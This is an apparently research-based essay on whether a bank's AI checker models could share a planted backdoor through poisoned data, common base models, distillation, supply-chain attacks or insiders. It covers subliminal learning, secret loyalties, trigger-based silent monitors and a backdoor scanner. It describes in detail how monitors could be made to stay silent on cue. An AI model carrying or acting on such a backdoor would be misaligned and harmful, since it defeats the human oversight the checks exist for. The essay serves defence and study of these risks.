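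These two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the news classifier had moved to a completely different job, whereas the agents went on doing similar work. A very high share of the agents' original examples, between a quarter and a half, were also poisoned. A real attacker would probably manage to poison far fewer, and a weaker backdoor might fade faster.

Dose can't be the whole explanation, because a backdoor survived further training in an agent with only 5% poisoned examples. In this test, the same team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of giving it examples to copy. The agent was rewarded only for completing the task. After three rounds, its task success had risen from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks. Even if it had, an agent that leaked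 a customer's data while completing the task would have earned the full reward.

Backdoors from pretraining may be less durable. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three cases and chose not to generalize from them.

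Fine-tuning can also hide a problem without removing it. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work in which a misaligned model was trained further on helpful and harmless conversations. The model no longer showed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it did when a prompt contained cues from the original training.

Suppose that B and C descend from the same tampered base, and that their planted tendency to stay silent survives as well as the behaviours in these experiments did. If each stayed silent on 40% of the attacker's attempts, both would stay silent on 16% of attempts if their failures were independent, and on up to 40% if they failed on the same attempts. If each stayed silent on 90%, both would stay silent on at least 80%, however much their failures overlapped. The 40% rate might deter a cautious attacker, because most attempts would raise an alarm, but the 90% rate would not.

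One possible defence is to look for the backdoor in the weights. Boisvert and colleagues tried a method that identifies how fine-tuning changed a model, then looks for unusual activity along those changes. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks.

The bank can avoid the problem altogether if B and C have different ancestors, provided it can find out what they are. Vendors don't always disclose this, though some tests can reveal a common ancestor.

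### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train a model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. This method, known as distillation, gives a small model some of the skills of a large one with relatively little compute. C may well have been trained this way, and its teacher could be a model that also taught B, or even A itself. The student gets none of the teacher's weights, but if someone has tampered with the teacher, its outputs may pass the tampering on to the student.

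A teacher model can pass harmful behavior to a student through training examples that openly show it. Boisvert and colleagues considered an attacker who can't touch the training data but can change what a teacher agent reads while it produces examples. The teacher sometimes takes a harmful action as a result, and the student is trained on the record. Before this training, the same manipulation worked on the students in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. Afterwards it worked in 100% and 92%. In the web experiment the teacher had 70 billion parameters and the student 8 billion, so the two could not have started from the same weights. Shared weights weren't necessary because the student copied the harmful action from the examples.

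A developer who reads the examples carefully might notice this. But outputs that look harmless may also pass something on.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw away any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. After this training, the student named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. Nief and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

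The student in these experiments usually started from the same base model as the teacher, and Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why this should matter. In simplified form, let the teacher's weights be the shared starting weights plus a small change Δ, which contains the love of owls and everything that goes with it. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. Now let the student take one small training step towards the teacher's output. With a learning rate of η, its weights move by:

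step ≈ η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, compare the step with Δ:

Δ · step ≈ η ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The step therefore does not move the student away from the teacher, and it generally moves it closer. This holds for any input, including lists of numbers and conversations about birds.

If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond to those weights through a different matrix, K. The part of the step that comes from Δ is then η KᵀJΔ, and its product with Δ can be positive, negative or zero. Transfer may still be possible, but this argument no longer predicts it. Even with shared weights, the argument gives only the direction of a small step, not how much of any particular trait the student will acquire.

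Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more concrete account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal activity. They found that telling a teacher model to love cats acts much like adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. The vector makes the teacher fond of cats, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as slightly different choices of numbers. A student with the same base can reproduce those choices by learning the vector, which makes it fond of cats too. In a model that represents cats differently, the same choices would not correspond to any particular trait.

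A backdoor could threaten the bank if it spread between models the way a fondness for cats does. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, gave a teacher model a harmless backdoor that made it answer in French at a certain cue, which it did 95.5% of the time. Students with the same base model then trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither French nor the cue. When the cue was present, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time, with individual students ranging from 15% to 39%. They never answered in French when it was absent.

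In that experiment, the students trained on both the lists and the probabilities the teacher had assigned to each possible next number. A student trained on the lists alone answered in French 8.5% of the time, and that took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. A vendor that only buys text from a rival's model would also lack the probabilities, which makes the transfer weaker.

Clean outputs can also strengthen this effect. Clarke and colleagues trained a student on 5,000 number lists from a teacher instructed to answer in German, and the student never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists from an ordinary model, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger appeared. They point out that developers sometimes distil one student from several specialised teachers. If one teacher has a hidden trait, the others' outputs could act as the clean data, and the student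 might then show the trait only in that teacher's speciality.

Researchers have argued about whether subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. A student with full fine-tuning, where every weight can change, named cats 3% of the time, against 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly. So the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, though full fine-tuning seems to need more data.

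The objection still partly holds for backdoors. When Feng and colleagues repeated the French experiment, full fine-tuning did not pass on the backdoor at any setting they tried, though they ran it with only one random seed. A vendor that retrains all of a model's weights may therefore be somewhat safer than these experiments suggest.

### Does the hidden signal cross between families?

If subliminal learning requires a shared base model, choosing vendors whose base models differ protects against it. The 2026 results seem to conflict on whether a shared base is required.

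Dubiński and colleagues report the main negative result. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of that skill to a Qwen student through answers to unrelated questions. But when they trained Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, on a Qwen teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student. Nemotron could learn the skill, since it scored 81% after direct training.

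Blank and colleagues also report that the effect doesn't cross between model families, based on a test with Qwen and OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. They took the steering vector for a trait from one model and checked whether it helped that model predict the other's outputs. OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. This supports their account of why the signal is specific to one model, but it is only indirect evidence about transfer because they did not train a student from one family on the other's outputs.

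Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen teacher model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap.

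In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most systematic attempt to separate the effects of starting weights, training data, model size and architecture. They trained thousands of small student models, varying each factor separately, and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. In every condition, far more students did so than chance would explain, so a student can pick up the teacher's preference without sharing its starting weights.

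Shared starting weights do help a great deal in some models, though. Among the Pythia models, 97% of students with the teacher's own base beat every control, and the median gain among those was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The OLMo results were less clear, and sharing the training data helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. If that holds for larger models, two vendors that pretrain separately on much the same public text may be a little less separate than they appear.

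| Experiment | What could pass | Same base model | Different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues, Qwen to Nemotron | Skill at counting letters | Accuracy rose from 27% to between 44% and 60% | 9.5%, against 9.3% for the control |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen to Llama | Preference for cats | Named cats in 57–80% of answers | A few percent |
| Tang and colleagues, Pythia and OLMo, both directions | Preference for an animal | 97% of Pythia and 86% of OLMo students beat every control | 14% of students beat every control |

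The teams asked different questions, which explains much of the conflict between their results. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a skill would transfer between models in one particular set-up, and a skill is harder to transfer than a preference. Feng and colleagues used a million lists, enough to reveal an effect that a smaller experiment would probably miss. Tang and colleagues tested whether a preference ever transfers, and they measured it by the probability of a single word, which can change well before a model's answers do. Their largest gains across different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's command of language. An attacker who doesn't control the student's training can't choose those settings.

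A result from Tang and colleagues fits this reconciliation less neatly. They also tried a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 pairs a teacher with a different base worked better than one with the student's own. But the teacher's probabilities can favour the word "bear" even where the text never mentions one. In another version, the researchers removed animal names from what the student learned, and almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. The preference therefore seems to pass openly, through the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names, rather than through a hidden signal. A vendor can't easily use this method with a rival's closed model, but it could with an open-weight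 one.

Ordinary prose also seems to cross between families more readily than numbers do, apparently because faint traces of meaning can remain after filtering.

None of these experiments tested whether a backdoor passes from one model family to another. A strong effect would be surprising, since a backdoor passed only partially even between models with the same base.

### What a different vendor's name rules out

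Suppose the bank knows only that A, B and C come from three different companies. It still knows very little about whether the models share poisoned public text, because all three companies may have collected the same documents. Differences in model size offer less protection than one might expect. Differences in data collection and later training offer some protection, but the bank can't see them.

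The bank also can't tell from the names whether its models share an ancestor. If B and C share a base model, it should appear as a single item that reaches both on the list of things an attacker could compromise. The bank should ask each vendor which weights it started from. If the vendors of B and C name the same download, replacing C with a model from another family would help more than adding a third checker built on that download.

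Distillation needs a separate question, because two models with different bases can still have had the same teacher. If that teacher's outputs openly contain harmful behaviour, both students can learn it whatever their bases. A hidden signal is much less of a concern when the students' bases differ. If a checker picked up a planted tendency to stay silent at the rate at which the Llama student picked up its preference for cats, it would still raise the alarm in more than nine out of ten attempts. A vendor loses this protection if it fine-tunes a copy of A's base on A's outputs, even if it sells the result under another name.

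The bank has the most freedom in choosing C, since a weak model doesn't have to be recent. It could choose a model that its developer pretrained from scratch and released before the models behind A and B existed. C could not then have inherited anything from those models, either through their weights or through training on their outputs. It could still have been trained on the same poisoned web page, unless the attacker published the page after C's developer had finished collecting training data.

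## Suppliers, software and insiders with access to several models

Even if the bank's three models share no training data or ancestor models, their vendors may use the same contractors, free software and cloud company. If one company builds all three, they also share its staff.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) publishes guidance on the AI supply chain with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from six other countries, and last updated it in March 2026. The guidance divides the chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It is meant for organisations protecting themselves, so it treats each component as a risk to one buyer or developer. The bank also needs to know whether a single compromise could reach several of its vendors, which for every component depends on where the attack occurs.

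| Component | Stays inside one developer | Crosses between developers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A developer's own private dataset | A public dataset, or a contractor that sells data to several developers |
| Models | One developer's finished weights, swapped in its own storage | An open-weight model that several vendors build on |
| Software | Code that a developer wrote for its own use | An open-source library that several developers install |
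| Infrastructure | One customer's account with a cloud company | The cloud company's own systems |
| Hardware | A tampered server delivered to one data centre | A tampered driver or firmware update from a chip maker |
| Third-party services | A contractor with one client | A contractor with several clients |

The agencies describe real incidents involving data, models and software. They cite none involving infrastructure or hardware, and say that most of the risks there resemble those of ordinary computer systems, though AI chips have their own drivers and firmware. A tampered driver could reach many developers at once, but using it to stop a checker from raising an alarm when a cue appears would probably be much harder than poisoning the checker's training data. There is far more evidence about software and contractors, mostly from 2026.

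### A scanner, a library and a data contractor

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services from many companies. On 24 March 2026 (27 March in some press reports), attackers put two tampered versions of it on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the tampered versions collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. The company behind the library believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. Security researchers linked the attack to the hacking group TeamPCP.

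One victim was Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attackers had used a scanner to reach a library, and the library to reach Mercor, which held information about three competing AI developers.

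Mercor confirmed the breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" that the attack on LiteLLM had affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim. When she wrote on 2 April, nobody had confirmed reports that the thieves might also have obtained datasets and details of secret projects belonging to Mercor's customers.

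Among Mercor's customers, Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Neither Meta nor Anthropic commented publicly. The main concern was that competitors might learn how these companies select and label their training data.

The stolen files may also have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The first lawsuit came on 1 April, and by 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Mercor denies the claims and calls them speculative, according to teiss's *Mercor faces class action lawsuits after data breach exposes contractor information*. In August, TechRadar reported in *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes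 of data* that terabytes of data from large organisations had leaked online after the LiteLLM breach.

These reports describe only theft and exposure, not altered training data or an altered model. So although several developers depended on Mercor, the breach was not a common-mode compromise.

To poison models through this breach, the attackers would have had to change Mercor's datasets as well as copy them. Mercor produces data to order, so they would probably have had to poison each customer's dataset separately, and each customer would have had a chance to notice. But developers use this kind of data for fine-tuning, where a small amount of poisoned data can be enough, as Boisvert and colleagues found.

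Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers expect outsiders to attack public sources, and so vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web text. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that an attacker would usually need an insider at the developer to reach the fine-tuning data. A break-in at a contractor may also provide access. Stealing information without changing anything can help with later tampering, because someone who knows how a developer filters its data can write poisoned examples that pass the filter.

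Two more attacks on shared software reached AI developers that spring. On 31 March, the system that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded a copy of the software library Axios that a North Korean group had tampered with. In May, an attack on TanStack, a set of open-source libraries, reached both OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) covers both incidents.

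In the TanStack attack, the malware got onto two OpenAI employees' devices and copied some credentials from internal code repositories. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had altered its software. Mistral (2026) found one affected developer device and no impact on its infrastructure. But the attack also led to the release of tampered versions of Mistral's software kits, which stayed public for about three hours, exposing its customers.

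So one tampered set of libraries had got inside two competing AI developers at about the same time. An attacker would still need several more steps to get from an employee's laptop to a model's weights, and neither company reported that the attackers had got that far.

### Tools that touch every model

In those incidents, tampered software gave attackers a way in, but tampered training software could also change models directly. This software reads the training examples, calculates how to adjust the weights and saves the result, so tampering with it can affect every model that a developer builds with it. Most checks would miss the tampering. Developers inspect the data before training and the model afterwards. They also confirm that the software is the version its publisher released, but this doesn't help if that version is malicious.

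In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious add-on they had built for a common training program. The attack also needed an accomplice to get poisoned images into the training data, but so few that they would normally have almost no effect. With the add-on, a single poisoned image was enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image datasets. The malware scanners the researchers tried did not flag the add-on, and tools for finding poisoned data and backdoored models missed the attack.

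The backdoor results come from image classifiers, and some other training programs give add-ons less access. If something similar worked on language models, an attacker might need far fewer than the 250 or so documents that Souly and colleagues used, at least against vendors that had installed the same add-on. A vendor that wrote its own training software would be safe from this attack, although its engineers could still tamper with the software.

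The bank can fix one version of this problem by itself. Rahaman and colleagues also found that a malicious add-on could alter a clean model's output while the model was running. If the bank runs B and C on its own servers with the same software, a fault in that software could stop both from raising an alarm, however carefully the vendors trained them.

The program that carries messages between the bank and its models poses the same risk. LiteLLM is one such program, and in March the attackers put their code in the part that relays requests. That code stole credentials, but code in that position could presumably have replaced B's score and C's verdict on their way back to the bank, and an audit of the models would have found nothing wrong. The bank could remove this shared dependency by connecting to C through separate software, which would cost much less than another vendor.

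A bank could also wait before installing updates. Waiting a few days to install each new version of LiteLLM would have avoided the March attack. But waiting also delays security fixes, and it protects the bank only if someone else notices the tampering first. People are likely to notice stolen credentials much sooner than a checker that omits one warning a year.

### Who can reach A, B and C

Employees may already have the access that these attackers had to steal. The risk is greatest when one company builds all three models, which can happen when a developer uses its own models to monitor one another.

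Most people at such a company still can't reach all three models. A researcher who fine-tunes A may have no access to C. The bigger risk comes from people who work on what the models share, such as the engineers who maintain the training software, the staff who prepare fine-tuning data for several models, and the administrators of the storage that holds finished weights. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor as well. Many of the people in these roles are junior, and Banerjee and Aarne note that their work is less visible within the organisation than an executive's.

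Tampering with a copy of a model is much easier than getting the company to use that copy. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee goes through the ways an insider might replace a company's main model and considers each difficult and likely to be discovered. His best guess is that the easiest way would be to give the tampered version some new ability and persuade colleagues to adopt it. Even that would be hard, because a company is unlikely to change its main model without broad agreement among its teams.

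In its January 2026 note, Forethought suspected that the leading companies did not reliably prevent such swaps. If so, a swap would probably be the easiest route to a secretly loyal model. This is compatible with Banerjee's view, since the easiest route can still be hard. But Banerjee was writing about the main model. A company might replace a small monitor like C with much less discussion, because fewer people would notice any difference.

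Executives have fewer people to persuade. They may be able to override security controls and influence the review of their own actions. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee adds that executives can use versions of the models without the usual safety training, and that AI will replace them later than most other workers. At present, an executive who wanted to corrupt three models would need engineers to do the work, and any of them might report it. That protection weakens as AI systems become able to do the engineers' work.

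Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents for what can happen when powerful people escape scrutiny. None of these cases involved a language model, but Volkswagen's is a fairly close parallel to a backdoor, because the cars ran cleanly when their software detected a test. Kwon and colleagues mention a possible example from AI in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A leading model already in use consistently consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though that alone does not show that anyone intended it.

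When the three models come from three companies, an insider at one company doesn't automatically have access to the other two models. The chief executive of A's vendor may be able to override every control there, but can't give orders to the staff who train B. Using several vendors therefore helps most against senior insiders, whom their own company is least able to restrain. It helps less if A's vendor also supplies the other two vendors, for example with cloud servers or a base model.

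It also helps less against a state. Banerjee expects several states to have covert access to people inside the leading AI companies by the time AI can automate AI research. A state with a recruit at each of the bank's vendors would still have to get the same trigger into three models, and any of the recruits could be caught or back out.

### Safeguards, and how attackers get past them

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise developers who use outside suppliers to quarantine and test data before using it, and to write audit rights into contracts. They also suggest training several models on different data and comparing the results, because a compromised model may stand out. This only works if the other models don't share the compromise, so a developer worried about Mercor's data would have to leave it out of at least one model's training data.

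Inside a company, the most direct safeguard is to require several people to approve a change. Banerjee and Aarne would apply this rule to training datasets, data filters and the release of new models. A dishonest engineer would then need an accomplice or a careless colleague to corrupt even one model.

A second attack on LiteLLM shows how such a rule can fail. On 21 October 2026, an attacker released another tampered version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that a release normally needed an authorised engineer and a second approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. That week the company had relaxed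 the rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could make a release. The attacker had stolen several staff members' identities, and used one to start the release and another to approve it.

The rule was meant to involve two people, but the system could only count accounts. Tying each approval to a physical device makes an account harder to use remotely, but that would not have been enough here, because the attacker also had the account of the organisation's owner, who could suspend the rule. A stricter approval rule on another part of the release system held until the attacker used the owner's powers to switch it off. A company whose chief executive can suspend such a rule has the same weakness, even if no account is stolen.

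Separate teams and build systems (the software that turns code and data into a finished product) limit what any one person can access. A company that makes all three models could have a different team train C with its own tools and store C's weights separately. An engineer who maintained A's training software would then have no access to C. This costs more because the company has to do some of the work twice. The separation also has to include senior accounts. LiteLLM introduced a new release system with isolated environments and more separation after the March attack, but in October the owner's account still gave the attacker access to every code repository.

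Companies can also divide knowledge among their staff. Banerjee and Aarne suggest having different teams build different parts of a data filter, so that few insiders know enough to write poisoned data that passes the whole filter. They concede that this slows people down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole filter. A contractor may know things that a developer is hiding from most of its employees, and Mercor's customers had reason to fear this.

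Logs help a company find out who changed what, though they don't prevent tampering. They are only reliable if the person responsible can't edit them, so a company can keep them in storage that accepts new records and never alters old ones. Wang believes the October attacker used several identities to avoid standing out in the logs, so the prospect of someone reading them seems to affect how attackers behave. Even a log that nobody can alter may point to the wrong person if the attacker used a stolen account. To restrain executives, somebody outside the company would also have to read the logs, and Banerjee recommends regular external audits of how companies deploy models.

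He thinks most of these security measures need little new research, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt them, because the measures slow down work. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to work faster, and the attack came the same week.

### How likely such an attack is

None of these authors estimates the probability of a common-mode compromise. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely ones, but a ranking of attackers is little guide to how often attacks will happen.

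Attacks on shared software are common. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Amazon had linked a North Korean group to a surge in attacks on open-source packages. Attackers whose aims are known mostly wanted something they could sell or use. In October, within about four and a half hours of the tampered release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Martin describes this as part of a pattern in which criminals use AI services and leave their victims with the bill.

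This fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that criminals have easier ways to make money than corrupting models. But a criminal who breaks into an AI supplier can sell the access to somebody with other aims. TeamPCP publicly sought partners among extortion gangs after the March attack, and a state could presumably buy from the same people. (Australian police have since charged two men whom they allege to be members.)

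Banerjee's case that defenders have structural advantages applies only partly to the bank. Once a vendor has shut out a dishonest insider, it can retrain the model with more confidence. But his proposal to monitor chat logs depends on attackers using AI research systems to do the tampering. Someone who bribes a contractor's employee or corrupts a library may leave nothing in those logs, and executives may be able to bypass the monitoring. Banerjee isn't confident that the leading companies have the necessary monitoring and logs. He also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable company to check its models.

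He expects serious attackers to wait. A loyalty planted in a model too weak to make much use of it gains the attacker little, and the attacker would have to plant it again in the next model, risking discovery each time. Once AI can automate AI research, a loyal model could pass the loyalty on by itself. In May 2026 he expected secret loyalties to become a serious risk "probably within a few years".

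Forethought expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic at about the same stage. It thinks that by then companies will more likely than not prevent model swaps, audit their models and keep tamper-proof records of all their training data, partly because AI will have sped up the engineering. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, Forethought expects that companies are more likely to have the first two measures without the records. In January 2026 it suspected that they were only doing the audits. The outcome depends on whether security improves faster than the models do, and LiteLLM's experience in 2026 is not encouraging.

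Waiting makes sense for an attacker who wants to seize power through AI. An attacker who wants to push a fraudulent change through the bank's payment software has no reason to wait, and needs only a simple backdoor in each model. But this attacker also has easier options, such as attacking the payment software directly or tampering with the program that carries the checkers' verdicts. Corrupting three vendors' models makes more sense for a state that wants to defeat the checks at many organisations at once. For now, the bank should probably worry more about the software that connects it to all three models.

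## Whether a weak model can be trusted against tampering

Even if the bank protects the software that carries C's verdicts, it still has to decide whether to believe them. So far it has believed them because C is too weak to scheme. That is a good reason to rule out a scheme of C's own, but carrying out a response that an attacker planted takes much less ability than scheming.

### What a scheme takes, and what a planted response takes

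To act on a bad aim it had picked up by accident, C would have to understand that it is a checker, plan which edits to let through while raising enough honest alarms to avoid suspicion, and hide the plan. A model that loses track of a long function is unlikely to manage all this.

With a planted response, the attacker has done this work in advance, and C only has to recognise a cue and report no concern. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that switches between two behaviours, depending on whether the trigger T is in the input x:

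p(y | x) = p_planted(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) if it does not

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The definition doesn't involve aims, beliefs or plans. C would also have nothing to conceal, because it really does behave normally without the cue.

A very small model can learn a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat one hostile sentence whenever a trigger appeared. The smallest, Google's Gemma 3 270M, has 270 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. It repeated the sentence for at least 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 7% of prompts without it. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, did only slightly better, at 100% and 0%.

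Size mattered more for a harder task, in which the trigger made the model write insecure code. The researchers tested only two models on this task, both with about 4 billion parameters or more, and the larger one did slightly better. So weakness does limit what an attacker can make a model do. But C's part in the attack is very easy, because C already answers "no concern" most of the time.

Bayes' rule gives the bank a way to work out how much C's weakness should reassure it:

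odds(dishonest | weak) = odds(dishonest) × P(weak | dishonest) / P(weak | honest)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of all honest models are as weak as C, but only one in a thousand models that scheme on their own are. The fraction is then 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so learning that C is weak cuts the odds that it schemes on its own by a factor of 500. But an attacker can tamper with a weak model about as easily as with a strong one. If half of all tampered-with models are also as weak as C, the fraction is 1, and learning that C is weak doesn't change the odds that it was tampered with. Those odds might even rise a little if attackers prefer small models because fewer people look at them.

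A model's weakness does give some protection against a planted loyalty that operates all the time, without a trigger. As Forethought describes it, such a loyalty draws on the model's full strategic awareness. C has little of that, so if it were given such a loyalty, it would probably behave oddly in ways people could notice. An attacker who understood this would plant a plain backdoor instead.

Limiting a model to a narrow task doesn't protect it from tampering either. According to the secret-loyalties research agenda, researchers have already planted a backdoor in a safety classifier by poisoning its training data.

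### Coordination arranged in advance

Separately trained models would normally have to communicate or reason about one another to collude. People sometimes coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever seems obvious to everyone, as when two friends who lose each other in a city both go to the main station. But models that went wrong by accident have no particular reason to find the same thing obvious.

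None of this is necessary if the attacker plants a common signal, because A, B and C can each respond to it without any information about the others. Similarly, two alarm clocks set for seven o'clock ring together even though nothing connects them.

Several reasons not to worry about spontaneous collusion don't apply when an attacker has trained the models to respond to a shared signal. The bank hides B's score from C so that B can't influence C's verdict, but both models read the same task and proposed edit, so one signal can reach both. The bank could also test whether its three models can coordinate, but they could fail every test and still respond to the signal, because they don't need to coordinate to do so. B can respond even though it has nothing to gain from A's success, since a trained response doesn't depend on a motive. An engineer who searches the models' written reasoning for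 signs of a conspiracy may find none, because the models never had to reason about one.

One protection remains, because the signal still has to reach each checker in a form that triggers its backdoor. Forethought points out that defenders can trust a model with this kind of backdoor as long as the password is absent, and asks how they might exploit that. For example, the bank could give C only the material it needs for its verdict. That would leave less room for a signal, but it would also give C less to judge by.

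Forethought describes a hypothetical worst case in which AI instances that have received a password pass it on to others they work with, until most of a company's AI workforce responds to it. C could do little to spread a password because its only output is a verdict.

### What smallness is good for

A better argument for C is that a small model is easier to check. Training cost grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A model with a twentieth of the parameters, trained on a twentieth of the text, therefore costs about one four-hundredth as much to train. If C's developer kept a full record of the training data, somebody could afford to train C again and compare the results, or to leave out a suspicious batch. (Retraining on the same poisoned data would only reproduce the backdoor.)

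C can also stay the same for years. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit covers one version of a model at one time. The vendors of A and B may release updates every few weeks, and each update makes the last audit less useful. The bank can audit C once, keep the file, and confirm before every use that nobody has altered it. But a frozen C falls further behind A each year and misses more.

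C's biggest advantage may be that the bank can inspect it. The bank holds C's files but may have access to A and B only through their vendors' servers. Researchers have also tested most of their detection methods on models of roughly C's size, so the published results apply better to C than to a leading model.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examined language models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German at a fixed trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity down into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so disabling them might not stop it. The researchers also knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, whereas the bank would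 have to find the trigger first.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft published a method for doing that, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in full. The method requires the model's files, so it would work on C but not on a model the bank can only query. It doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, a clean model for comparison, or further training.

Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this in four steps.

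1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It tries pieces of those strings as triggers and scores the effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
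4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 they had made and two they had downloaded, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code, though in one of those five the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

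These are good results for a scanner that relies on so few assumptions, but the test was fairly easy. All 41 models with a fixed response had the same trigger and planted sentence. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to make them contained the trigger. An attacker who slips a few hundred documents into a huge training set would be tampering with a far smaller share of it, and the model might memorise those documents less well. The researchers also weighted the signals in step 3 differently for the two kinds of backdoor, and used a different test for each in step 4. A defender who doesn't know what to look for would have to try several versions of the scanner.

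Microsoft's summary also says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be one defence among several. The paper adds that it mainly covers fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to be more selective.

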